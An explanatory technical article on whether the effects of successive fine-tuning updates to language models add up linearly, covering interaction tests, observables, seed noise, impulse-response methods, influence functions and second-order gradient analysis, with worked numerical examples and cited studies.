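# Whether the effects of successive fine-tuning updates add up linearly

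## What it means for training effects to add up

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights so that the model's outputs come closer to what its developers want. Developers usually pretrain the model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data to change its behaviour, for instance so that it follows instructions or refuses certain requests. They often fine-tune in several stages, and a stage meant to improve one skill may damage another. If the effects of these stages added up, developers could measure each stage separately, starting from the same model, and sum the results to predict the combined effect. Researchers who study additivity try to find out when that prediction is accurate.

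A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights. The smallest unit of training is the *gradient step*. In each step, the training program computes a *loss* on a small batch of examples, a number that is high when the model gives the right output a low probability. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. In the simplest version, the weights θ become θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and the learning rate η scales the step. The *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. AdamW, a standard optimizer for fine-tuning, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, so each step depends partly on earlier ones. Two models with identical weights can therefore react differently to the same data if their optimizers hold different averages, so the *state*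 of a model in training has to include both the weights and these averages. Many experiments save computation with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product it adds to them.

An *update* here means any training intervention that changes the weights, from one gradient step to a whole fine-tuning stage. An *observable* is a number that measures behaviour, such as a loss or a benchmark score. The *effect* of an update is the observable's value after the update minus its value before.

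### The test with four models

Take a base checkpoint and two updates, A and B. The test compares the base checkpoint itself, a copy that received only A, a copy that received only B, and a copy that received A and then B. Write Y_0, Y_A, Y_B and Y_AB for the observable in the four models. Additivity predicts that Y_AB equals Y_0 plus the two separate effects, and the *interaction* is whatever remains:

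I = Y_AB − Y_A − Y_B + Y_0

If a benchmark score is 50 for the base model, 56 after A alone and 53 after B alone, the additive prediction for both updates is 59. If the measured score after both is 57, the interaction is −2.

Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates set out the theory of this comparison for agricultural experiments in the 1920s and 1930s (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026, *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*). Yates defined the interaction as a lack of additivity and multiplied it by one half, so studies that follow his convention report values half as large as those from the formula above. A field can receive two fertilizers at once, but a model receives updates one after another, so applying B before A produces a fifth model with its own interaction.

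Wang (2026), in *Intrinsic-Extrinsic Coupling in Learning Dynamics*, ran a version of the test on BERT, a small language model that was learning to sort user requests into categories, ten new categories at a time. The two interventions were a direct edit to the final layer's weights, which restored the model's ability to recognize an old category, and replay, which mixes stored old examples into new training. Wang trained four copies from the same checkpoint for 32 more steps and counted their correct answers on 600 requests. The copy with neither intervention got 495 right, the edited copy 500, the copy with replay 578, and the copy with both also 578. The interaction is 578 − 500 − 578 + 495 = −5. The edit added five correct answers without replay and none with it. Equivalently, replay added 83 without the edit and 78 with it, but as Wang points out, these are two descriptions of one measurement,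 so neither confirms the other. Each count comes from a single run.

### Sums along the path and sums from the base

There is a sum of training effects that always comes out right, and it is easy to mistake for evidence of additivity. Measure the effect of A at the base checkpoint, then measure the effect of B at the checkpoint that A produced:

Y_AB − Y_0 = (Y_A − Y_0) + (Y_AB − Y_A)

The term Y_A cancels, so the equation holds for any four numbers. Likewise, over a hundred updates, the changes from each checkpoint to the next sum to the total change, because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once (a telescoping sum). A chart that divides a model's total gain among its training stages will therefore add up exactly even if every stage interacted strongly with the ones before it. Wang gives a small example in which each training run in a series included one more edit than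 the last. The four edits contributed 0, −3, −1 and −3 correct answers, which sum to the total change of −7. Wang cautions that these values apply only to that series and do not carry over to another starting point.

Additivity is the claim that the effects still sum to the total when B's effect is measured from the base checkpoint. This replaces Y_AB − Y_A in the telescoping sum with Y_B − Y_0. The difference between those two quantities is the interaction, so A and B interact when B has a different effect on a model already trained on A than on the base model. Only the sum from the base is useful for prediction, because computing the telescoping sum requires training the whole sequence first.

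B's effect can change for two reasons. Training on B's data may produce a different weight change when the model starts from different weights, because the gradients depend on the weights. Or the weight change may be the same but affect the observable differently from the new starting point.

The test is harder to pass with more than two updates. For three, the error of the additive prediction equals the sum of three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction, so the effects of every pair can add exactly while the effects of all three do not. Measuring every interaction among n updates in a fixed order requires 2^n models, one for each subset, while checking only the final prediction requires n + 2.

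### Dose and order

People often call a system linear when they mean that doubling the dose doubles the effect, but neither this property nor additivity implies the other. Suppose update A moves a coordinate x, update B moves a coordinate y, and both coordinates start at zero. If the observable is x² + y², doubling A quadruples its effect, yet the effects of A and B add exactly. If the observable is x + y + xy, each update alone has an effect proportional to its dose, but their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects by xy. Linear response, the approximation behind many attempts to predict training effects, requires both properties, so experimenters have to test them separately.

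Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, use one error measure for proportionality and another for the sum of two perturbations. They added small vectors to the internal activations of GPT-2-style models without changing the weights, and both errors stayed mostly below 0.2 over a limited range of perturbation sizes. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, edited single neurons in Llama 3.2 and found that the response to one edit was nonlinear in its strength and that pairs of edits interacted. Neither experiment involved training, so they illustrate proportionality and additivity but don't settle how fine-tuning updates behave.

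Order independence is a third property. If the effects of A and B add exactly whichever comes first, both sequences must end at Y_0 plus the same two effects. A difference between Y_AB and Y_BA therefore refutes additivity for at least one of the orders. This difference, the order effect, equals the interaction for A then B minus the interaction for B then A. Such differences are to be expected in neural networks because each update shifts the point at which the next gradient is evaluated (*The Order Is The Message*, 2026). For two small plain gradient steps, the leading part of the difference is called the Lie bracket, which Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) measured directly in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*.

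Two updates can give the same result in either order and still interact, because the interaction can be equal in both orders without being zero. Wang's example uses a single weight, z, which starts at 0. Updates A and B each add 1 to z, so their order doesn't matter. If the observable is z², its value is 0 in the base model, 1 after either update alone and 4 after both, so the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. Similarly, adding two separately computed weight changes to the base model, known as adding task vectors, makes order irrelevant, but the effects on behaviour can still interact.

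### The choice of observable

The example with z² shows that an interaction can come entirely from how one measures the model. This also happens with quantities that researchers report. For a question with two possible answers, a model's *logit* z is a raw score that the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts into the probability of the right answer. Suppose the logit starts at 0 and each of two updates adds 2 to it, whichever model the update is applied to.

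| Observable | Base | A only | B only | A then B | Additive prediction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.26 | −0.28 |
| Log-probability | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.44 | −0.46 |

The effects add exactly on the logit. On the probability, each update alone contributes 0.38, so adding both contributions to the initial 0.50 predicts 1.26, which is above the maximum of 1. Adding the effects on the log probability also predicts an impossible value, one above zero. The training is the same in every row, so whether the two updates add depends on which quantity is measured.

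*Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review, calls an interaction *removable* if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. For yes-or-no data, it recommends trying the logistic scale, which is the logit in the table. In a simulated example with 1,000 observations from the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a regression finds a significant interaction in the raw outcome but none in its logarithm. By contrast, shifting the observable or multiplying it by a nonzero constant never creates or removes an interaction.

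If updates have additive effects on logits, a developer who cares about probabilities can add the effects to the starting logits and then convert the result to probabilities. This is harder for a benchmark score, which averages over many questions with different starting logits. The developer has to convert the logits for each question separately, because generally no single transformation of the average gives the correct score.

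Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order. The 2007 review gives the example of a reversal, where B helps the base model but harms the model that has been through A. No such rescaling can make those two effects equal. Wang's result is also of this kind. The edit raised the count from 495 to 500 without replay but left it at 578 with replay, and no order-preserving rescaling can make an increase equal to no change. Even with replay, though, the edit affected a finer measure, the margin between the score of the right answer and that of its strongest rival. On a stored example from the repaired category, this margin rose from 7.13 to 7.65. The model was already answering correctly by a wide margin, so the increase could not change the count.

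### Noise and the size of an interaction

Two runs of the same update rarely produce the same model. A random seed determines the order of the training examples and, in LoRA, the starting values of the added matrices. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one LoRA configuration for reasoning in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent on a 1,000-question test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. Controlling only one source of randomness may not reduce this variation much. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0072 across five runs when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when the initial weights changed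 as well. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) traces part of the effect of data order in fine-tuning to the optimizer's stored averages.

This noise affects an interaction more than a single effect, because an interaction combines more runs. The base checkpoint is fixed, but the other three models are each trained. If their runs are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the interaction has standard deviation √3 σ. With σ at 4.4 points, that is 7.6 points, so an apparent interaction of 5 points from one run of each model would be very weak evidence of a real one.

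Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate how many seeds a comparison of two recipes requires. Detecting a true difference Δ at the 5 per cent level nine times out of ten takes about 2 × (3.24 σ/Δ)² seeds per recipe, or 11 for a difference of 6.3 points. For an interaction of that size, the leading 2 becomes a 3, so each of the three trained models needs about 16 seeds. These figures are rough, especially when σ is estimated from three runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which derives seed counts for speech models from six runs, describes its counts as accurate only to an order of magnitude. Starting B from the same checkpoint that supplied Y_A cancels some of the noise, but the result may then hold only for that run of A.

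Repeating runs with different seeds can also reveal interactions that a single seed would hide. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, combined five design changes in the pretraining of small language models and ran 16 of the 32 possible combinations. With one seed, the statistical model had as many coefficients as there were runs, so the noise could not be estimated directly. An indirect estimate was about 0.020 nats (the unit of the loss). Repeated runs gave an estimate of 0.0036 nats, and six of the ten pairwise interactions could then be distinguished from noise. The study tested design choices made before training, not successive updates, but the arithmetic of the test is the same.

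*Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) notes that a predicted interaction combines the errors in all four values, which need not cancel. A method can therefore predict Y_AB closely and still get the interaction badly wrong.

To compare interactions across observables with different units, one can divide by the size of the separate effects, as Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez do:

normalized error = |I| / (|Y_A − Y_0| + |Y_B − Y_0|)

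The absolute values in the denominator keep a gain and a loss from cancelling. In the table above, the error is 0 for the logit and 0.37 for the probability. It is 0.5 when two equal updates are fully redundant, meaning that both together achieve no more than either alone. Sengupta concludes that the gains in the pretraining study "mostly combine". The main exception was the interaction between Muon, an optimizer, and a hybrid design that replaced most of the attention layers. The study's averages imply that Muon lowered the loss by 0.063 nats without the hybrid and by 0.038 with it, which gives a normalized error of about 0.22. That figure assumes that a three-way interaction is negligible, because the 16 combinations the study tested can't separate it from the interaction between this pair.

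The ratio can mislead when the effects differ greatly in size. For Wang's edit and replay it is 5/88, or 0.06, even though the edit lost its entire effect. When both effects are close to zero, a trivial error can make the ratio enormous, and Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez limit this by setting a minimum value for the denominator. Noise also pushes the ratio upward, because the ratio uses the absolute value of the error, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. Suppose two updates add exactly and each is worth 5 points, on a test with the seed-to-seed spread that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found. A single run of each model would then miss the additive prediction by about 6 points on average, giving a normalized error of roughly 0.6 when the true value is zero.

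## Impulse-response analysis applied to training

An update's effect changes as training continues. A batch of examples may immediately lower the loss on a test, but most of that gain may disappear within ten steps. The four-model test gives a single number for the end of a sequence, whereas an *impulse response* is the difference that one brief perturbation makes at each later step, compared with the same run without it.

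### The impulse response of a linear system

Let u_t be the size of the perturbation at step t and y_t the resulting change in the observable. In the simplest kind of system,

y_t = h_0 u_t + h_1 u_(t−1) + h_2 u_(t−2) + … = Σ_k h_k u_(t−k)

where h_k is the response k steps after a perturbation of size one. Anyone who has measured these numbers from a single perturbation can predict the response to any sequence of them. The formula rests on three assumptions. *Superposition* is the engineering name for additivity, and *proportionality* means that doubling a perturbation doubles its effect. *Time invariance* means that the same perturbation has the same effect whenever it arrives.

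Gradient descent satisfies superposition, proportionality and time invariance when the loss is λθ²/2 for a single weight θ and the learning rate η is fixed. The curvature λ is then the same everywhere, and each training step multiplies both θ and any earlier shift in θ by 1 − ηλ. With ηλ = 0.5, a shift of 0.30 shrinks to 0.15 after one step and 0.075 after two. If the learning rate changes during training, the factor changes too and time invariance fails, although the effects of separate shifts still add. If the curvature varies with θ, superposition and proportionality also fail, because one shift moves θ to a value where another shift fades at a different rate.

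*Many-body approach to the dynamics of batch learning* (Wong, Li and Tong, 1999) derives the response of a single-layer network with very many inputs to adding one example to the training set. The new example's gradient shifts the weights, which changes the network's outputs on the old examples, whose gradients then partly counteract the shift. A function G(t, s) describes how a perturbation at time s affects the weights at time t. In general, G depends on both times. For a squared-error loss, the curvature is constant and G depends only on the elapsed time t − s, as time invariance requires.

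Different parts of the perturbation in their network fade at different rates. When there are more weights than examples, part of it lies in directions that the examples don't constrain, and that part fades only with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. Language models also have far more weights than most fine-tuning sets have examples, so there is no reason to expect every response to keep halving, as in the sequence 0.30, 0.15, 0.075.

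### Twin runs and two pulses

To measure an impulse response in training, an experimenter saves the full state at a checkpoint, including the optimizer's stored averages, and trains two copies from it. Both copies train on the same examples in the same order with the same random numbers, but one also receives a *pulse*, a short standardized perturbation such as one gradient step on a chosen batch. The impulse response is the difference between the two copies' values of the observable at each later step. If the optimizer uses momentum, its stored averages spread the pulse's effect on the weights over several steps.

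Using the same data order and random numbers in the perturbed and unperturbed runs removes much of the seed-to-seed noise from the comparison. A second unperturbed run is a useful check, since any difference from the first must come from the hardware or software. If the pulse replaces an ordinary step instead of being added as an extra one, the measured difference also includes the effect of skipping that step's batch.

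Suppose the twin runs give the response 0.30, 0.15 and 0.075, and a second, identical pulse follows one step after the first. Superposition and time invariance predict a response of 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 just after the second pulse. But suppose the observable has a ceiling of 1, each pulse closes 30 per cent of the remaining distance to it, and each ordinary step halves the gain so far. The first pulse's effect has then fallen to 0.15 when the second arrives, so the second adds only 0.30 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.255, and the total is 0.405.

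| Change from the unperturbed run | Just after first pulse | Just after second pulse | One step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pulse only | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Second pulse only | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Additive prediction | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Both pulses | 0.30 | 0.405 | 0.2025 |

The interaction just after the second pulse is −0.045, and the normalized error is 0.1. This interaction arises even with a simple quadratic loss, because each gradient step closes a fixed fraction of the distance to the minimum and so gets smaller as the model approaches it. The earlier textbook case was additive because each perturbation shifted the weight by a fixed amount, whereas the gradient in a training pulse depends on the current weights.

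Only the run with the second pulse alone, in the second row of the table, can distinguish an interaction between the pulses from a change in the learning rate. Without it, an experimenter who saw the second pulse add 0.255 instead of 0.30 might conclude that the pulses interact. But if the learning rate had fallen by 15 per cent between the pulses, the second would add 0.255 whether or not the first had come before it. Time invariance would then fail while additivity held exactly, since 0.15 + 0.255 = 0.405. The complete experiment therefore needs four runs and amounts to the four-model test repeated at every step.

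The interaction also depends on the spacing between pulses. When the pulses are two steps apart, 0.075 of the first effect remains and the interaction is −0.0225. At three steps, the interaction is about −0.011. An experimenter who spaces the pulses widely could miss an interaction that is clear between neighbouring steps, unless part of the first effect is permanent.

### The second-order Volterra term

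The simplest formula that allows for such interactions adds the products of pairs of perturbations:

y_t = Σ_k h_k u_(t−k) + Σ_j Σ_k h_jk u_(t−j) u_(t−k)

The double sum is the second-order term of a *Volterra series*. Its entries with j = k make the response to a single pulse not proportional to the pulse's size, and those with j ≠ k make two pulses interact. In the example, h_01 and h_10 sum to −0.045.

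Because this term multiplies the two pulse sizes, doubling both pulses raises the additive prediction from 0.45 to 0.90 but quadruples the interaction from −0.045 to −0.18, so the normalized error doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Almost any smooth system looks additive if the pulses are small enough, so additivity with tiny pulses is weak evidence that large updates also add up linearly.

When a third pulse follows one step after the second, the pairwise term does not account for the whole effect. Just after the third pulse, the additive prediction is 0.525. Including the three pairwise interactions lowers the prediction to 0.435, and the true value is about 0.442. The small remaining difference is a three-way interaction, which requires a third-order term. The second-order term removes most of the error here, but measuring it means estimating 5,050 separate coefficients if responses last for 100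 steps. It also assumes that those coefficients stay the same throughout training.

Potter (1998), in *Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions*, used a third-order Volterra series to show what a linear analysis of economic data can miss. In that model, the response to a shock depends on the shock's size and sign and on earlier shocks, whereas the linear analysis reduces all of these responses to a single curve.

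### Tools from econometrics

Economists want to know how output or employment responds to a sudden change in interest rates or government spending, but they can't run the same economy twice, so they have to estimate the response from one recorded history. The older method fits a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each variable from the recent values of all of them, and runs it forward from a shock. If the model is slightly wrong, its errors can accumulate at longer horizons. Jorda (2005), in *Estimation and Inference of Impulse Responses by Local Projections*, proposed a separate regression for each horizon instead. For the response four quarters after a shock, the outcome four quarters ahead is regressed on today's shock and past data, and the coefficient on the shock is the estimated response. These *local projections* don't require a model of the whole system. They generally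 have less bias than a vector autoregression but more variance.

The same method could save computation in training. An experimenter could apply small pulses at randomly chosen steps of one long run and regress later losses on them, without training a twin run for each pulse. The result would be an average over all the states the run passed through, so it could hide a response that was strong early in the run and weak later.

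Potter compared four definitions of an impulse response, which all contain the same information only when the system is linear. One is the twin run, which compares two runs whose shocks differ at a single moment. Its drawback is that in a nonlinear system the difference between the runs also depends on later shocks. If y_t = f(y_(t−1)) + v_t and f is curved, today's shock passes through f tomorrow and again the day after, when its effect depends on where tomorrow's shock has put the system.

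Potter therefore averaged over future shocks, defining the *generalized impulse response* as the forecast made with knowledge of today's shock minus the forecast made just before it. This difference varies with the shock and the history, so Potter treated it as a random quantity with a distribution rather than as one curve. *Impulse response analysis in nonlinear multivariate models* (Koop, Pesaran and Potter, 1996) extended the approach to several variables.

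In training, later batches correspond to later shocks. A pair of twin runs measures the response for only one data order. A more general result requires many pairs, each with its own order. The spread among the pairs matters as much as their average, because a pulse that helps under half the orders and harms under the rest has an average effect near zero.

Another extension lets the response differ between conditions. In *Fiscal Multipliers in Recession and Expansion*, Auerbach and Gorodnichenko estimated the effect of government purchases in many OECD countries and let it vary smoothly with the state of the economy. In the common two-state version, the regression has one coefficient for shocks during a recession and another for shocks during an expansion. Similarly, in training, one could measure the response to the same pulse at an early and a late checkpoint, or before and after a fine-tuning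 stage.

Gonçalves, Herrera and colleagues (2023), in *State-Dependent Local Projections*, examined when this method gives the right answer. It works for shocks of any size if something outside the system determines the state, but if the shocks themselves can change the state, it recovers only the response to an infinitesimally small shock. For example, a large spending programme may end the recession in which it began, after which the economy responds as it does in an expansion. In their simulations, estimates of the effect of government spending were off by as much as 40 per cent. They also found that real shocks are often large, with news about military spending producing shocks of up to 13 standard deviations.

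Fine-tuning normally falls into the unfavourable case, because every update changes the weights, which are part of the state. Small pulses at the base checkpoint and at a fine-tuned checkpoint measure how sensitive the model is there. A whole fine-tuning stage moves the model from the first checkpoint to the second, so neither measurement alone gives the stage's effect.

### The response to a single gradient step

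The response to training data has a simple form for one small gradient step on one example. Write f(x) for the model's output on input x and suppose the step trains on input x_o. The output on x changes by approximately

Δf(x) ≈ −η [∇f(x) · ∇f(x_o)] dL/df(x_o)

The last factor is how sensitive the loss is to the output on x_o. The product in brackets, the *neural tangent kernel*, measures how much a weight change that alters the output on one input also alters the output on the other. If the two gradients are perpendicular, training on x_o leaves f(x) unchanged to first order.

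Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, followed how such influence accumulates step by step during fine-tuning. They suggest that it explains some false answers, since a model trained on the response to question B may reuse its phrases when answering question A. They also explain a result in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When DPO runs for too long on responses that the model did not itself produce, even the preferred responses become less likely. Multiplying the effect of the first few steps by the length of the run would not predict this.

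This kind of decomposition explains a run by adding up the effect of each update, calculated with the kernel at that point in training, because the kernel changes as the weights change. Predicting the whole run from the base checkpoint requires holding the kernel fixed. That is justified for idealized networks with infinitely wide layers, in which the kernel stays constant during training, but not for real networks.

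In *The training response law explains how deep neural networks learn*, Nakazato (2022) measured how the one-step response changes as tiny convolutional networks are trained to label 16-bit strings 0 or 1. Nakazato divided each response by the remaining error on the training example, so a smaller error alone could not explain a smaller result. After an initial phase, the normalized response, averaged over 100 runs, still fell roughly as a power of training time. Training on one string also weakened the response to a string that differed by one bit, but had little effect on the response to one that differed by 12. An update can therefore weaken the effect of a later update on similar data, as in the two-pulse example.

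*A simple theory for training response of deep neural networks* (Nakazato, 2024) reproduces the power-law decay in a network with one hidden layer. The network converts a logit z into an output between 0 and 1, along a curve that flattens towards either end. The normalized response is proportional to the square of the curve's slope, because the slope scales both the gradient passed back to the logit and the change in output that the changed logit produces. Near a target of 1 the slope is about e^(−z), so z grows at a rate proportional to e^(−2z). Therefore e^(2z) grows in proportion to training time, and the squared slope falls in inverse proportion to it, which is a power law.

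When the target lay between 0 and 1, where the curve is not flat, Nakazato found that the response quickly settled at a constant value. When a tenth of the labels were wrong, the response kept falling but no longer followed a clear power law, and some hidden units permanently stopped responding. The decay thus depends partly on the loss and the observable. These networks minimized a squared error. The log-probability loss used for language models cancels one of the two slopes, and tracking the logit instead of the probability removes the other. The flattening of the curve would then not weaken the response, though a loss of responsive units still could.

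### Influence functions and susceptibilities

An influence function predicts how an observable would change if one training example counted for slightly more throughout training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, use a definition that they trace to work by Koh and Liang in 2017. Let θ be the weights that minimize the average loss over N examples, and add a small extra weight ε to the loss L_i of example i. The minimum then moves at the rate

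dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L_i(θ)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss. Multiplying this by the gradient of the observable gives the example's influence score. Counting the example twice corresponds to ε = 1/N, and deleting it to ε = −1/N.

The inverse curvature has a simple interpretation in terms of impulse responses. Extra weight on an example perturbs the model a little at every training step. In the textbook case with one weight, a gradient g contributes ηg per step, and each contribution then fades by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step. Over a long run they accumulate to

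ηg [1 + (1 − ηλ) + (1 − ηλ)² + …] = g/λ

which is the gradient divided by the curvature. For a response of 0.30, 0.15, 0.075 and so on, the corresponding sum is 0.60. An influence function is thus the total of an impulse response over all later steps, provided that training runs until the weights settle.

Fine-tuning often stops well before that. The formula also holds the curvature fixed and leaves out the order of the data and the optimizer's state. Because influence is a derivative, the scores of different examples add by construction. The predicted effect of giving a thousand examples more weight is the sum of their scores, even if the examples are near-duplicates and the first hundred would have produced almost all of the effect.

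In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues replace the single minimum with a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior in Bayesian statistics. They consider a small shift in the training data, for example from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, toward computer code or legal text. The *susceptibility* is the first-order change that this shift causes in the average value of an observable tied to one component of the network.

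No retraining on the shifted data is necessary, because the derivative of an average is a covariance. If weights w have probability proportional to e^(−nL(w)), where n sets how sharply the distribution concentrates on low losses, and the data shift changes the loss L by s ΔL(w), then the average of an observable f changes at the rate

dE[f]/ds = −n Cov(f, ΔL)

at s = 0. If f tends to be high for those nearby weights that do well on the new data, shifting the mixture toward that data raises f. Baker and colleagues draw the nearby weights by a method that adds noise to gradient steps (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics). In a transformer with 3 million parameters, the pattern of susceptibilities separated groups of components with different functions, including the induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared earlier in the text.

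For the quadratic loss with one weight, the covariance formula gives the same g/λ as the influence function. The covariance formula doesn't require inverting the Hessian, and it allows for some variation in curvature around the trained weights. But the posterior doesn't represent training time, so a susceptibility leaves out order effects, such as the difference between training on code first and training on it last. It also leaves out anything that a short fine-tuning run does before reaching its final weights.

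### Retraining on influential examples

Luo and colleagues checked influence predictions by retraining. They fine-tuned four open-weight models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, mainly to study abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For each model, they scored the training examples by their influence on the log-probability of abstaining responses to 300 held-out questions. They selected the examples predicted to strengthen abstention most and those predicted to weaken it most, and either counted the selected examples twice or deleted them. Each intervention affected 2.5 per cent of the data. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order, and they tracked the difference from an unmodified run throughout training. This is a twin-run design with a sustained perturbation instead of a pulse.

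The predictions did poorly. Counting examples twice or deleting them had unstable effects on the abstention rate, sometimes in the wrong direction, and stronger weighting did not consistently produce stronger effects. Luo and colleagues saw the same when they studied refusal of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter model. On HarmBench, where a higher score means safer behaviour, the unmodified run scored 0.841. Doubling the weight of examples predicted to strengthen refusal lowered the score to 0.816, and doubling the weight of those predicted to weaken it raised the score to 0.863. Deleting random examples changed the score more than either, lowering it to 0.806, so the reversal may be noise.

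However, when Luo and colleagues kept the selected examples' instructions but rewrote the responses to favour or oppose the target behaviour, abstention moved in the intended direction in all four models, and by more than when they rewrote random examples. On HarmBench, rewriting the examples predicted to help so that they opposed refusal cut the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. Rewriting the examples predicted to strengthen abstention often caused a large early shift that gradually decayed, while the effect of rewriting those predicted to weaken it could keep growing late in training. Luo and colleagues point out that these results do not test the influence formula itself, because rewriting an example changes its gradient.

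It is hard to tell which assumption failed in the reweighting runs. The scores used an approximate Hessian and assumed that training had reached a minimum and that the effects of all the selected examples add. They also predicted a log-probability, while the test counted abstentions. If the size of the intervention were the only problem, smaller changes in weight should bring the results closer to the prediction, but their smaller effects would be harder to distinguish from noise.

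## Two small updates from one checkpoint, tested on nine models

The smallest test of additivity uses two gradient steps. Because the steps are short, one can calculate how much their combined effect should differ from the sum of their separate effects, then compare this with the difference measured in a real network. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko did this for pairs of steps as part of a larger set of measurements on nine language models with 82 million to 7 billion parameters.

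### Why the second step misses the sum

Let θ_0 be the weights of the base checkpoint, and let L_A and L_B be the losses on two tasks. At θ_0 these losses have gradients g_A and g_B and Hessians H_A and H_B. A plain gradient step on task A moves the weights by −ηg_A. The step on B then starts from this new point, where the gradient of L_B has changed. To leading order, the change is the curvature of L_B multiplied by the movement, so the gradient is now about g_B − ηH_B g_A. Taking the second step gives

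θ_AB ≈ θ_0 − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

The first three terms are the additive prediction, and η²H_B g_A is its error. Training on B first gives an error of η²H_A g_B instead. Subtracting one endpoint from the other removes everything the two orders have in common:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The expression in brackets is the Lie bracket. Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, derived it for training on several kinds of data. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, showed that what the formula leaves out is at most a constant times η³ if the Hessians don't change too abruptly near the base checkpoint.

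A model with a single weight is enough to check the algebra. Let L_A = (θ − 1)²/2, with its minimum at 1, and L_B = (θ + 1)², with its minimum at −1. At the starting point θ = 0, the gradients are g_A = −1 and g_B = 2, and the curvatures are H_A = 1 and H_B = 2.

| Value of θ | η = 0.1 | η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B only | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Additive prediction | −0.10 | −0.20 |
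| A then B | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| B then A | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Error of the prediction, A then B | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Order effect | −0.04 | −0.16 |

With η = 0.1, the step on A moves θ to 0.1. The gradient of L_B there is 2.2 instead of 2, so the step on B moves θ by −0.22 instead of −0.20, an error of −0.02. The formula gives the same error, 0.01 × 2 × (−1) = −0.02. The Lie bracket gives the order effect, 0.01 × (−2 − 2) = −0.04. The match is exact because the curvature of these losses is constant.

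Doubling η doubles the separate movements but quadruples both the error and the order effect. The error therefore grows from 20 to 40 per cent of the predicted movement.

In Wang's example with z², both orders gave the same result, which differed from the sum. The same can happen to the weights. Suppose L_B also has its minimum at 1, so that L_B = (θ − 1)². With η = 0.1, the separate steps move θ by 0.1 and 0.2, which predicts 0.3, but both orders end at 0.28 because the first step brings θ closer to the minimum and so makes the second step smaller. With one weight and quadratic losses, order matters only if the two minima are in different places. In Rukhovich and colleagues' formula for many weights, order can also matter because the product of two curvature matrices can depend on the order in which they are multiplied.

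### Three kinds of second-order effect

These formulas describe the weights, whereas a developer usually cares about an observable Y, such as a loss. Let ∇Y be the gradient of the observable at the base checkpoint and F its matrix of second derivatives. Expanding Y in the same way gives the interaction for A then B:

I_AB ≈ η²(∇Y · H_B g_A + g_A · F g_B)

The first term arises because B's data produce a different weight change after A has been applied. The second is the *joint interaction* of two fixed weight changes. It is the same in either order, so it cancels from the order effect, which is η² ∇Y · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

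An experimenter who compares only the two orders can therefore miss most of an interaction. In the one-weight example with minima at 1 and −1, suppose the observable is θ² and η = 0.1. Then θ² is 0.01 after A alone, 0.04 after B alone, 0.0144 after A then B, and 0.0064 after B then A. The interactions are −0.0356 for A then B and −0.0436 for B then A, but the order effect is only 0.008.

A third quantity, *self-curvature*, makes the effect of a single update grow out of proportion to its size. For update A it is ½η² g_A · F g_A. This term is already part of A's separate effect, so it cancels from the interaction, as it did for the observable x² + y².

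The three quantities multiply different derivatives by different vectors, and a small value of one doesn't limit the others. They also don't have to become noticeable at the same step size. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko predicted that the three step sizes would be within a factor of three of each other, and designed their experiment partly to test this.

### The design of the experiment

The nine models were DistilGPT-2, three sizes of Pythia (160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters), GPT-Neo-1.3B, OPT-1.3B, TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B-Instruct. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko attached a rank-16 LoRA adapter to the attention layers of each model and trained it for 300 AdamW steps on an equal mixture of five tasks: SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), RTE (whether one text implies another), ARC-Easy (school science questions)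 and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text). They used the result as the base checkpoint for all later measurements, which they repeated with three random seeds.

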